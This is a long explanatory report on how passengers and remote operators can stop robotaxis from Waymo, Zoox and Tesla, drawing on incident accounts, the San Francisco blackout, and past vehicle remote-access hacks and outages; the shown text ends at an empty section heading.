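Passengers in a Waymo, Zoox or Tesla robotaxi can ask the car to pull over, but the companies' instructions for riders don't mention any control that applies the brakes directly. The driving software usually controls where and when the car stops. If Elliot Slade had asked his Waymo to pull over, the request would have gone to the same software that had just driven him into a closed lane.

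### What each car offers

The table compares four cars, using Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi that Tesla launched in Austin in September 2026.

| Car | What a passenger can use | What the car does | Steering wheel and pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar | "Pull over" in the app or on the cabin screen; call to Support | Looks for a safe spot and stops there | Yes, but off-limits to riders |
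| Zoox robotaxi | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen; call to Support | Pulls over once conditions are safe | No |
| Tesla Model Y | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app; call to Support | Stops at the nearest safe location | Yes, but not for riders |
| Tesla Cybercab | The same, plus an overhead Stop button and a door lever | Pulls over; a full pull on the lever stops it in its lane, except perhaps at high speed | No, apart from some test cars |

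Waymo puts the on-screen option for stopping the car under the cabin preferences, along with settings such as temperature, so a frightened passenger may take a while to find it. The app also has a button for this. Riders may use only the screens and the seat and window controls. Tesla gives control of a Model Y only to uniformed first responders who show identification to a camera on the car, according to its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026).

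Zoox cars have an emergency button above each row of seats, but it only calls Support. The person who answers can ask the car to pull over, contact emergency services or do both. Zoox warns that the call may take a moment to connect. If a rider taps "Pull Over" instead, Support speaks to them through the cabin audio to confirm the request. Confirmation should prevent some accidental stops, but at 30 miles an hour the car travels another 13 meters every second the conversation lasts.

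The Stop button between the Cybercab's ceiling lights sends a pull-over request, ends the ride and connects the passenger to Support. Tesla says that pulling over may take longer on a highway.

If the danger is immediate, or the car doesn't respond to the request, a Cybercab passenger can pull the door lever all the way up. This mechanically opens the door while the car is moving, and the car then stops in its lane "as soon as safely possible". At highway speed, the car may pull over instead. Tesla warns that ending a trip this way without an immediate danger can cause a serious or fatal accident. The lever is the only control in the table that Tesla or its rivals describe to riders as a way to stop in the lane.

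Unfastening a seat belt is a less reliable way to stop the car. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) tells first responders that the car is designed to park when a passenger unbuckles or a door stays open, but this advice is meant to keep the car from driving off while people work around it. Tesla tells riders only that the car might pull over or cancel the trip if they misuse their belts. A passenger who unbuckled to force a stop would also be unrestrained when the car braked.

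Passengers can open the doors themselves once the car has stopped. In a Waymo, the first pull on the handle unlocks the door and the second opens it, a company spokesperson told The Daily Dot. Zoox has two emergency handles, which are meant for riders who can't reach Support or whom Support has told to leave at once. But getting out can be dangerous, which is why some passengers in Wuhan stayed in their stalled Apollo Go cars.

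### Why a pull-over request can fail

A pull-over request gives the driving system a new goal. The system has to find a free stretch of curb or shoulder, check that nothing is in the way, plan a path there, then steer and brake. It may do this with the same map, sensors and software it uses for the rest of the trip.

How well the request works therefore depends on what has gone wrong. If the car perceives the road correctly but has a bad route, such as one that leads in circles, the request may solve the problem by giving it a new goal. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it may choose to stop among road workers. It may also reject every available space as unsafe and keep driving.

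In Slade's case, a prompt request would not have shortened the drive through the closed lane much unless the car had braked soon afterward. If it had kept its speed while looking for a safe spot, it might have gone just as far.

Tesla's advice for collisions has the same weakness. A Tesla robotaxi that detects a collision is designed to stop in its lane and call Support. If the car is still moving after a collision, Tesla tells passengers to tap "Pull Over". But the car may still be moving because it failed to detect the collision, so the passenger has to rely on the same software that may have missed it. If someone is under the car, tapping the button could also cause the car to drag them, as a Cruise robotaxi did to a pedestrian when it pulled over.

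### A stop that works the brakes

A more direct stop button would send its signal straight to the brake controller, without waiting for the software to find a place to stop. Many ordinary cars have a similar control. If the driver holds the electric parking brake switch while the car is moving, the car brakes to a halt.

A button that controlled the brakes would still rely on the driving system to steer around bends, so the car could still crash if the system misjudged where the lane runs. But pressing the button would brake the car even if the system had failed to notice a danger.

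A button could also make the driving system stop the car in its lane immediately. The software would still carry out the stop, but it would not have to find a parking place, so it would have fewer chances to make a mistake. The Cybercab's lever may work this way. Tesla does not explain whether the lever acts on the brakes directly, but the exception for high speeds suggests that software affects the response.

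When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, an employee called a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat. Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features* reports that the monitor had a "Stop in Lane" control that riders did not. On one early trip, according to Teslarati, a monitor pressed it when the car seemed to have trouble with a UPS truck parking in front of it. Tesla evidently thought a trained employee might need to stop the car faster than it could pull over.

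Zoox's test cars, which carry a safety operator, have a brake pedal and a red dashboard button that disengages the automated driving system. Zoox (2025) instructs first responders to make sure the car is in Park before they press the button, so it may not be an emergency stop.

### What happened when passengers needed help

Mike Johns, an AI consultant (not the journalist who interviewed Slade), was on his way to the Phoenix airport when his Waymo began circling a parking lot. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reports that the car went around eight times. A support agent suggested over the speakers that the car might have a "routing issue". The agent said they could not control the car but were trying to pull it over, and told him to use his app.

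Mike Johns objected that the problem was "between you and the car, not my phone", and said it took about five to seven minutes to solve. If the car was circling the parking lot at 10 miles an hour, firm braking would have stopped it in just over a second and within 3 meters. Stopping suddenly there is fairly safe, so a direct stop button would have been useful.

A Tesla robotaxi also circled a parking lot in 2025, and the Tesla employee on board as safety monitor did not intervene. InsideEVs reports that the passenger called support after the car began its sixth loop. The first agent said the car seemed to be "failing to make progress". A lap later, a second agent joined the call and stopped the car, but about a minute after that it began to creep forward at one or two miles an hour.

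Tyler Crawford's ride in Austin was more dangerous. In early 2026, his Waymo entered a construction zone and veered into the opposite lane, toward oncoming traffic, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Crawford filmed the incident and called customer service, but he had trouble reaching the right person and waited more than five minutes for useful help. Waymo responded that complex road conditions can require unconventional detours.

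Five minutes is far too long in that situation. Two cars approaching each other, each going 35 miles an hour, close a gap of 150 meters in about five seconds. Even an immediate stop might not have been the best response, because it would have left Crawford's car standing in the wrong lane. Stopping would have reduced the force of a collision and given an oncoming driver more time to brake, but the car had to return to its own side of the road to get out of danger.

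A Tesla robotaxi in Dallas created a problem by trying to pull over in April 2026. It had missed its exit and continued onto a highway, where traffic was passing at 80 to 90 miles an hour, according to the passenger's post in the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. The screen displayed a message that the car was looking for a safe place to stop. A support agent came on the line, but the connection dropped seconds later.

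OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, names the passenger as Chris Ramos and reports that a person had to intervene, but doesn't specify who or how. A button that requested another pull-over would have been little use to Ramos, because the car was already trying to pull over.

Passengers and companies may also disagree about whether a stop was safe. Becky Navarro said her Waymo stopped on Austin's MoPac Expressway in 2025 and would not let her group out while other drivers honked. According to IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*, Waymo replied that the passengers had pressed "pull over" and that the car had stopped beside a sidewalk on a 30 mph road, where they could have left at any time. If Waymo is right, the car pulled over as requested, but the passengers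 did not know how to open the doors or did not think it was safe to get out.

These cases are weak evidence of how often pull-over requests fail, since a passenger whose request works has no reason to post a video. But they show that calling support is a poor substitute for a stop control, because a dangerous situation on the road can be over within seconds.

### The Cybercab's on-screen joystick

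In September 2026, two Cybercab riders, Matthew Skrzypczak and David Moss, posted videos of a screen they apparently weren't supposed to see. It showed a virtual joystick for driving the car with a finger. According to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026), swiping up or down would probably move the car forward or back, and swiping sideways would turn it. The screen also had buttons to stop the car and sound the horn. Neither rider managed to move the car.

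The joystick seems to be for moving a car that has already stopped. Both videos showed signs that the cars had recently been at a Tesla charging station, so staff may use the joystick to line a car up with a charger. TechSpot (2026) also suggests that it may only be for limited repositioning, and reports that the screen showed a prompt to close the cabin doors.

Tesla lets first responders take control for a similar purpose. Its *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* tells them to ask Tesla's support staff for control so that they can briefly move the car somewhere safer. They must be in uniform and show identification to a camera on the side of the car. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* quotes instructions confirming that people can sometimes move the car with "onboard vehicle controls". Passengers don't have this access, and even a police officer sitting in the car could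 hardly complete these checks in time to prevent a crash.

### Should passengers have a hard stop button?

A hard stop button would make the car brake at once, wherever it was. One objection is that passengers may press it by accident. Evinced, an accessibility company, describes a blind rider who tried to read the Braille on Zoox's overhead emergency button and set off a call by pressing it lightly. A short conversation cleared up the mistake, but if the button had braked a moving car, pressing it could have injured someone.

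Drunk passengers, children and pranksters could press the stop button without good reason. Even if this were rare, a large service would have needless stops every week. Waymo was providing more than 150,000 trips a week in late 2024, according to Lake. If one trip in 10,000 had a needless stop, that would be more than 15 a week.

Other people can be a threat too. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* points out that nearly all the tools riders have are indirect. But a passenger being harassed by someone outside usually needs the car to leave, so stopping could make things worse. Waymo lets riders change their destination during the trip, which may help more.

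The most serious objection is that a sudden stop in a fast lane is dangerous. Suppose traffic on the Dallas highway was moving at 85 miles an hour and the driver behind noticed the Tesla from 100 meters away. If the Tesla was traveling at 40 miles an hour, the speed in the Miami Herald's headline, the driver had about five seconds before reaching it. If it had stopped, the driver would have had only 2.6 seconds. A frightened passenger might press the button without checking the traffic behind, and checking might be hard in a car with no mirrors.

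Designers can reduce accidental and frivolous use fairly easily. They can put the button under a cover or require a long, firm pull, as Tesla does with its door lever. Cabin cameras can help identify pranksters, and companies could fine them, as they already fine riders who leave cars dirty. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* ban children under 13 and require anyone aged 13 to 17 to ride with an adult. Zoox carries younger children but makes parents or guardians responsible for belting them in.

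Asking passengers to confirm a stop, as Zoox does for pull-overs, would prevent more needless stops but could make the button too slow. A car could instead start braking gently when the passenger presses the button and brake harder if they keep holding it. An accidental touch would then cause only a brief slowdown.

An emergency stop button is harder to design for high speeds. At 25 miles an hour, firm braking stops a car in about 3 seconds and 16 meters, and drivers on city streets expect others to stop. At 70 miles an hour, it takes about 8 seconds and 122 meters. A button could stop the car in its lane at low speed and make it pull over at high speed, much as the Cybercab's lever may do. Many modern trains have a similar compromise, in which the driver can delay braking after a passenger pulls the emergency handle so that the train doesn't stop in a tunnel.

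The drawback is that a train has a driver to make that judgment, whereas a robotaxi would leave it to the driving software. On a freeway, the passenger would again depend on the software to find a safe place to stop, even if it had just driven past a line of cones. Alternatively, the button could slow the car to a moderate speed and turn on its hazard lights, whatever the software perceives, and the software could then look for a place to stop. This would limit how fast the car could hit a worker or a parked truck, though it would not make a freeway stop safe.

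The case for a hard stop button is therefore strong on city streets and in parking lots, but weaker on freeways. Passengers could misuse the button, so it needs careful design, but they can already interrupt a trip by asking the car to pull over or, in a Cybercab, by opening a door.

A company can't count on passengers to notice a mistake and press a stop button, because some of them fall asleep. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Only about 3 percent of such calls end with a trip to the hospital. A button in the cabin also wouldn't have helped the Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio or the Zoox that drove into smoke, because both cars were empty.

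## What can a remote operator do, and how quickly?

If an empty robotaxi makes a dangerous mistake, somebody outside the car has to notice it. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff, but these workers mostly wait for a car to send a query, and the companies have published little about whether the staff can stop a moving car.

### What remote staff can do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an early public account of the job, compared it to phoning a friend. A car in an ambiguous situation sends a question to a remote worker. In one example, a car at a construction site with unusually arranged cones might ask which lane they close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The worker can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, but the driving system decides whether to follow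 the advice.

Waymo still describes the job in much the same way. In early 2026, Waymo and six other developers sent letters answering Senator Markey's questions about their remote staff. Interiano's reply for Aurora is one of those letters. The table compares the answers from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox.

| Company | Who asks for help | What remote staff can do | Low-speed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car | Answer questions, suggest a path | Can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
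| Tesla | The car or a rider | Give advice, change the path or destination, lock or unlock doors, reboot systems | Can drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Zoox | The car | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None |

Waymo reserves its 2 mph tool for a car stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can make the car creep forward a short distance with its wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

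Tesla gives its staff the most direct control, but they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla told Markey that this control lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Seven weeks earlier, Tesla vice president Lars Moravy had told senators that the controls for "go, stop, steer" cannot be accessed from outside the car, according to *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, though Moravy may have meant that remote commands always pass through the driving system, which has to grant access.

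### Who can order an immediate stop?

Waymo, Tesla and Zoox did not tell Markey about any command that makes a moving car brake immediately. None of them gave a complete list of commands, so they may have one. A 2024 California law provides for remote operators to be able to immobilize a car, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

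The companies can at least tell a car to pull over. Zoox's support staff can do this when a rider calls, and Waymo gave its San Francisco fleet this order during a blackout in December 2025. The driving system then has to find a place to stop, so the order can fail for the same reasons as a passenger's request.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, comes closest to describing a remote stop. It told Markey that in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene, its staff may direct a car to "safely stop" while they assess the situation. The driving system still carries out the stop.

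Police officers and firefighters generally have to phone the company for help. Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that the city's firefighters can't always get through to Waymo and that its remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car.

### How long a remote stop takes

Suppose a police officer sees a robotaxi speeding down a closed freeway lane. Before the car begins to brake, the officer has to realize that something is wrong and reach the company, and a remote worker then has to find the right car, look through its cameras, decide to stop it and send the command.

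The table shows how far a car travels during each step at 70 miles an hour (31.3 m/s). We allow 30 seconds for answering the phone, the limit California now sets for calls from first responders. The network delay is Waymo's figure for its staff abroad. The car brakes firmly, at 4 m/s². The other times are our assumptions.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The officer notices the car and dials | 10 s | 313 m |
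| The company answers | 30 s | 939 m |
| A worker finds the car and views the scene | 15 s | 469 m |
| The worker decides and sends the command | 3 s | 94 m |
| The command reaches the car | 0.25 s | 8 m |
| The car brakes to a stop | 7.8 s | 122 m |
| Total | 66 s | 1,945 m |

The car travels almost two kilometers, about three times as far as Elliot Slade's Waymo seems to have driven in its closed lane. Answering the phone in 10 seconds instead of 30 would shorten that distance by 626 meters, while having the command arrive instantly would shorten it by only 8.

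Network delay has nevertheless had much of the political attention. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers, warns that even milliseconds count and criticizes how much the delays vary. The last column below converts its figures into distance:

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 3 to 4 m; 16 m at worst |
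| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 6 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | 9 m, then 2.5 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 10 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is plausible, because a remote driver has to keep correcting the steering while reacting to an old picture. Delay matters less for a stop command, because a worker sends it only once and the car carries it out. Even May Mobility's worst delay would add only 16 meters to the stopping distance.

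A remote stop is much faster if the car alerts staff itself, because nobody has to notice the problem, make a phone call or work out which car is involved. Waymo told Markey that a car receives advice, on average, "a matter of seconds" after requesting it, including the time the worker takes to look and respond. Waymo also designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about a tenth of a second.

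Rushing the worker's decision is also risky. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, according to an NTSB investigation that Markey's office cites. The case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will reject unsafe advice.

### When the car does not ask for help

Waymo's remote staff do not watch cars to see whether they need help. Tesla's remote staff watch a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. Zoox says it monitors its fleet, but its remote staff get involved in a car's driving only after the car sends a request.

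A silent failure therefore triggers neither an automatic stop nor a request for help from remote staff, because both depend on the car detecting its own mistake. In Waymo's example from 2024, the car can send staff a question about which lane the cones close because it has detected that they might close one. If it had classified the closed lane as open, it would not have sent the question.

Hiring more or better remote staff does not help when a car makes a dangerous mistake and doesn't ask for help. Suppose a fleet makes 100 dangerous mistakes and the cars ask for help with 80 of them. If remote staff resolve 90 percent of those requests in time, they deal with 72 of the mistakes and 28 remain. If they resolved every request in time, the 20 mistakes the cars didn't ask about would still remain.

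Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the "whole point" of remote operations is to have people available when the system does not respond as it should (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). By that standard, a service that waits for requests does only part of what it should.

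Waymo's cars request advice from remote staff in some ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed. Requesting advice about every unusual row of cones will sometimes prevent a mistake, but the car still has to detect the cones, and the extra requests take up staff time.

Having people watch the cars continuously instead would take far more staff. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, though many of the cars are parked at any time. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, so if the average ride took 20 minutes, about 800 cars would be carrying passengers at once. One observer for each of those cars would require more than 11 times as many people on duty. Even then, observers may not pay attention. Uber's operator in Tempe was streaming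 a television show even though she had only one car to watch.

### Alarms that do not depend on the car's judgment

Passengers can report a danger, as Slade tried to do, if somebody answers. Tesla's remote staff respond to riders as well as to cars. A company could also have a worker look through the car's cameras whenever a passenger asks to pull over, in case the passenger has noticed a danger. Police officers, road workers and other drivers can see a car from outside, but they need to know whom to call and how to identify the car.

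A company could get a faster alarm by having its computers compare each car's position with a list of closed lanes and alert a worker as soon as a car entered one. This would work even if the car had not recognized any cones, because a car can usually measure its position accurately even when its map is wrong about the lane. If the list is correct, the company should already have routed the car around the closure, so the alarm would mainly be useful when that routing fails.

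A company can also look for several cars making the same odd move. Suppose one car in 1,000 leaves its mapped lane at a given spot for no clear reason. If these events were independent, two or more cars in a group of ten would do so in only about one group in 22,000. When several cars do leave the lane there, they are probably all reacting to the same thing. The cause may be harmless, such as a badly parked truck, so a person would have to check.

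Such an alert needs at least two cars to make the same mistake, so it could have helped on May 18 only if more than one of the seven Waymo cars entered the same closure.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began stopping at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

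Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. The more than 1,500 stoppages therefore average about two per car, though some accounts describe them as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it, according to a city spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Beta Tested*. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. He kept sending locations over the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

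Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least three such cars, which held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars, and first responders moved two themselves.

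### How the requests piled up

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests came in at once that staff fell behind, and some cars waited in place for an answer.

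A small increase in requests can cause very long delays. Suppose 70 workers take 30 seconds over each request, so they can handle 140 a minute. If 130 requests arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If 160 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes. Waymo's workers return to a general pool after each request, so a surge in San Francisco could also slow answers to cars in other cities.

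Waymo told the city that the surge also delayed answers on the first responders' hotline. An officer who wanted to report a dangerous car that evening could have waited behind dozens of calls about stalled ones. Waymo has since introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first. Requests to stop a moving car are rare and can't wait, so it would be safer to give them their own phone line and staff.

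Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a company has enough remote staff for the next emergency. All seven developers refused to tell Markey how often their staff help cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not say when it would have more capacity. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people or offers fewer robotaxis. Reducing the number of cars may be more dependable in a sudden emergency, because it does not require finding trained workers at short notice.

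### Why a fleet-wide stop has more time

Waymo eventually paused its service in the blackout area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company can send a single order like this to every car without having a worker look through each car's cameras.

The order can also come much later and still prevent most incidents if the danger lasts for hours. If a danger lasts for a time *H* and incidents are spread evenly over it, an order that takes effect after a delay *d* prevents a share 1 − *d*/*H* of them. For a freeway lane that is closed for eight hours, an order after 30 minutes prevents 94 percent of the incidents, and one after two hours prevents 75 percent. But a stop command that takes 66 seconds comes too late for a single car that spends 20 seconds in the closed lane.

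During the blackout, the main delay was deciding to give the order. Waymo told the March hearing that it had not paused service immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. It had also received overly optimistic estimates of when the power would return. Waymo could have stopped taking new bookings in the area while it finished trips in progress, which would have reduced the number of cars at dark intersections without stranding anyone.

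Waymo has acted sooner since then. On November 18, 2026, it paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, it halted all service in the city from 4 a.m. (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). A storm forecast gives a company hours to take its cars off the streets, so nobody has to recognize a flooded road through a car's cameras.

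An earthquake would come without such warning, and it could disrupt the mobile networks that carry the order. A year before the blackout, a federal advisory committee warned that a power cut or heavy phone traffic could slow communication between driverless cars and their human advisers, leaving cars stopped in dangerous places. Bryant Walker Smith quoted this warning to senators in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026) and criticized Waymo for not planning for a wider outage.

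Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that the company can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at traffic lights that have lost power do not need confirmation from remote staff. This should shorten the queue for those staff, but the alert still has to reach the cars before the network fails.

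## What dangers does a remote stop command bring?

A company that can stop its cars over a mobile network has to prevent outsiders from doing the same. It also has to guard against its own staff, who may stop a car maliciously or send the command to the wrong one. A forged command that makes one car pull over is usually a nuisance, but one that makes 1,000 cars brake in their lanes could cause crashes and block ambulances across a city.

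### Insiders and mistaken orders

In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns wouldn't stop. They had all bought the cars from a dealership that installed a device for disabling the starter if a buyer fell behind on payments. Police accused a former employee of sending the commands with a colleague's password, according to *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010).

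The dealership had closed the man's own account when it let him go. According to a news report quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010), he first looked up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 and began working through it alphabetically. The dealership at first thought the cars had mechanical problems. The device kept cars from starting, so victims were stranded at home or at work. The same password would have been far more dangerous if it had worked on moving cars.

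People can give a wrong stop order without malice. A police officer may misread a car's number over the phone, or a remote worker may pick the wrong one of two identical cars at an intersection. By one account, Baidu's own engineers ordered the mass stop in Wuhan. Someone posing as a police officer could also try to trick a remote worker into stopping a car. Evan Allard, who directs an intelligence center in Connecticut, said that many attackers get in by deceiving people rather than by using sophisticated techniques, according to CT Mirror (2026). The worker therefore has to verify the caller, which takes time.

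### What tests of remote access have found

In July 2015, a magazine reported that researchers had remotely hacked a Jeep and affected its brakes, steering, throttle and ignition. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) examined 30 reports of thefts or malfunctions that owners thought hackers might have caused. It confirmed none of them, and 26 had arrived after the article appeared.

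Fiat Chrysler and its mobile carrier blocked the researchers' way in across the whole network within days, but repairing the vehicles took much longer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), Fiat Chrysler had fixed about 75 percent of them by April 2016 and almost 99 percent by July 2017. A robotaxi company can update its fleet much faster. Waymo took two weeks in June 2026.

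The researchers got in through the car's radio unit, so they did not need a stop command. Leaving out a remote stop therefore does not protect the brakes if attackers can reach them through another connection.

In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, investigated what manufacturers can do remotely to their own vehicles. It tested a new Chinese bus from Yutong and a three-year-old Dutch one from VDL inside a mountain, isolated from outside networks. Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power systems over a mobile connection meant for updates and diagnostics, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025). In theory, the company could use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates wirelessly.

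Fortune (2025) went further than Ruter, reporting that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter reported no actual shutdown. According to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called a remote shutdown technically possible but found no evidence that anyone had carried one out.

Yutong calls remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says its wireless updates need the bus operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. It also says the connected unit has no link to the brakes or steering. That last claim could be true without contradicting Ruter, because a bus that loses its power supply will stop even if nobody touches the brakes.

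In a September 2026 review for Movia, Copenhagen's transport agency, the consultancy EY found no reason to consider Chinese buses less secure than others (Bussmagasinet, *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns*, 2026). But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses (EconoTimes, *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, 2026), so its review can't settle the disagreement between Ruter and Yutong.

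The most recent demonstration involved a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup truck. An Australian television program asked security researchers to simulate a carmaker's remote access and show how someone could abuse it. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that the researchers needed physical access to install their software and could then control it remotely. They used their own internet connection and did not access BYD's servers. To turn off the lights and start the wipers, they also connected a device to the truck's internal wiring.

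BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). The objection is fair if the question is whether a stranger could break in remotely, but the researchers set out to show what someone who already had access could do. The researchers also credited BYD with separating the truck's systems well enough to prevent them from accessing the cameras.

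All these vehicles had human drivers. If a bus loses power, its driver can still try to steer it to the side of the road, but a driverless car depends on its driving system to do that. None of the tests involved a remote stop built for a robotaxi, so they do not show how likely an attack on such a stop is.

### When one fault stops many cars

A device meant to immobilize stolen cars can also disable cars that haven't been stolen. In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working after their alarm modules lost a satellite connection. Drivers reported sudden engine shutdowns, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). A dealer suggested sabotage but had no evidence. Porsche said the system was specific to Russia and not its responsibility, according to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*.

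A company can also cause such a failure while protecting itself. Intoxalock makes breath-testing devices that keep drunk drivers from starting their cars, and which stop working unless a service center recalibrates them regularly. After a cyberattack on March 14, 2026, Intoxalock paused some of its systems as a precaution, and some customers whose calibration was due could not start their cars. Intoxalock estimated that 7 to 10 percent of its 6,000 Connecticut customers, or 420 to 600 people, needed a calibration during the disruption. It began granting 10-day extensions four days after the attack, CT Mirror reported.

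In both cases, the cars were designed to need a working connection or a recent approval and became unusable without one, so nobody had to send a stop command.

### What should a car do when it loses its connection?

A driverless car that accepts remote stop commands needs a rule for what to do when the connection fails. If it stops whenever the signal drops, poor coverage or a jammer (a transmitter that drowns out the signal) can halt it. If it keeps driving, nobody can stop it remotely until the connection returns.

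When a remotely driven car without a driving system of its own loses its connection, it has to brake because nobody is steering it. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* simulated this using about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a city street, each with one vehicle following another. The front car braked at 3.4 m/s² as soon as it lost its connection. If the driver behind took two seconds to react, 49 to 73 percent of the scenes ended in a rear-end collision, depending on how the researchers modeled that driver. When the front car braked half as hard, the figure fell to between 19 and 35 percent.

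These percentages are not crash rates, because the simulation did not include how often connections fail or how often another car is close behind. Many scenes also came from successive moments of the same drive. But the percentages do show why braking immediately is a poor default.

One proposal for remotely driven cars is a "free corridor", the path a car would follow while braking if it lost contact. The remote driver sees the path on a screen and has to keep it clear. A long corridor may force the car to drive slowly, while a short one requires it to brake almost as hard as it can.

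A driverless car can keep driving without a connection, so it has more options. The table compares three rules for an imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day. We assume that each car loses its connection once a day, for 10 seconds on average, and that one in 20 of these gaps is longer than 30 seconds.

| Rule | Needless stops per day | How long the car is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
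| Stop at once | 1,000 | Only while it brakes |
| Stop after 30 seconds | 50 | Up to 30 seconds, plus braking |
| Drive on | 0 | Until the connection returns |

Each car is out of contact for one second in every 3,600. If the company needs to stop one car a week and the gaps are random, cars that keep driving during the gaps will miss about one command in 70 years. If they instead stopped as soon as they lost contact, they would avoid that one failure but make about 25 million needless stops.

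Gaps in the connection are not always random, however. An earthquake could cut the network just when the company needs to halt its fleet. An attacker could also jam the signal, which would halt every jammed car if the cars are designed to stop at once when they lose it. If they drive on instead, jamming matters only when one of them already needs a remote stop.

A reasonable compromise is for the car to ignore short gaps in its connection and, after a longer one, finish its trip or park somewhere safe. It could allow more time where its map shows a tunnel. During a long regional outage, many cars would still look for parking at once, so the company would need to spread them out.

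### Designs that limit the damage

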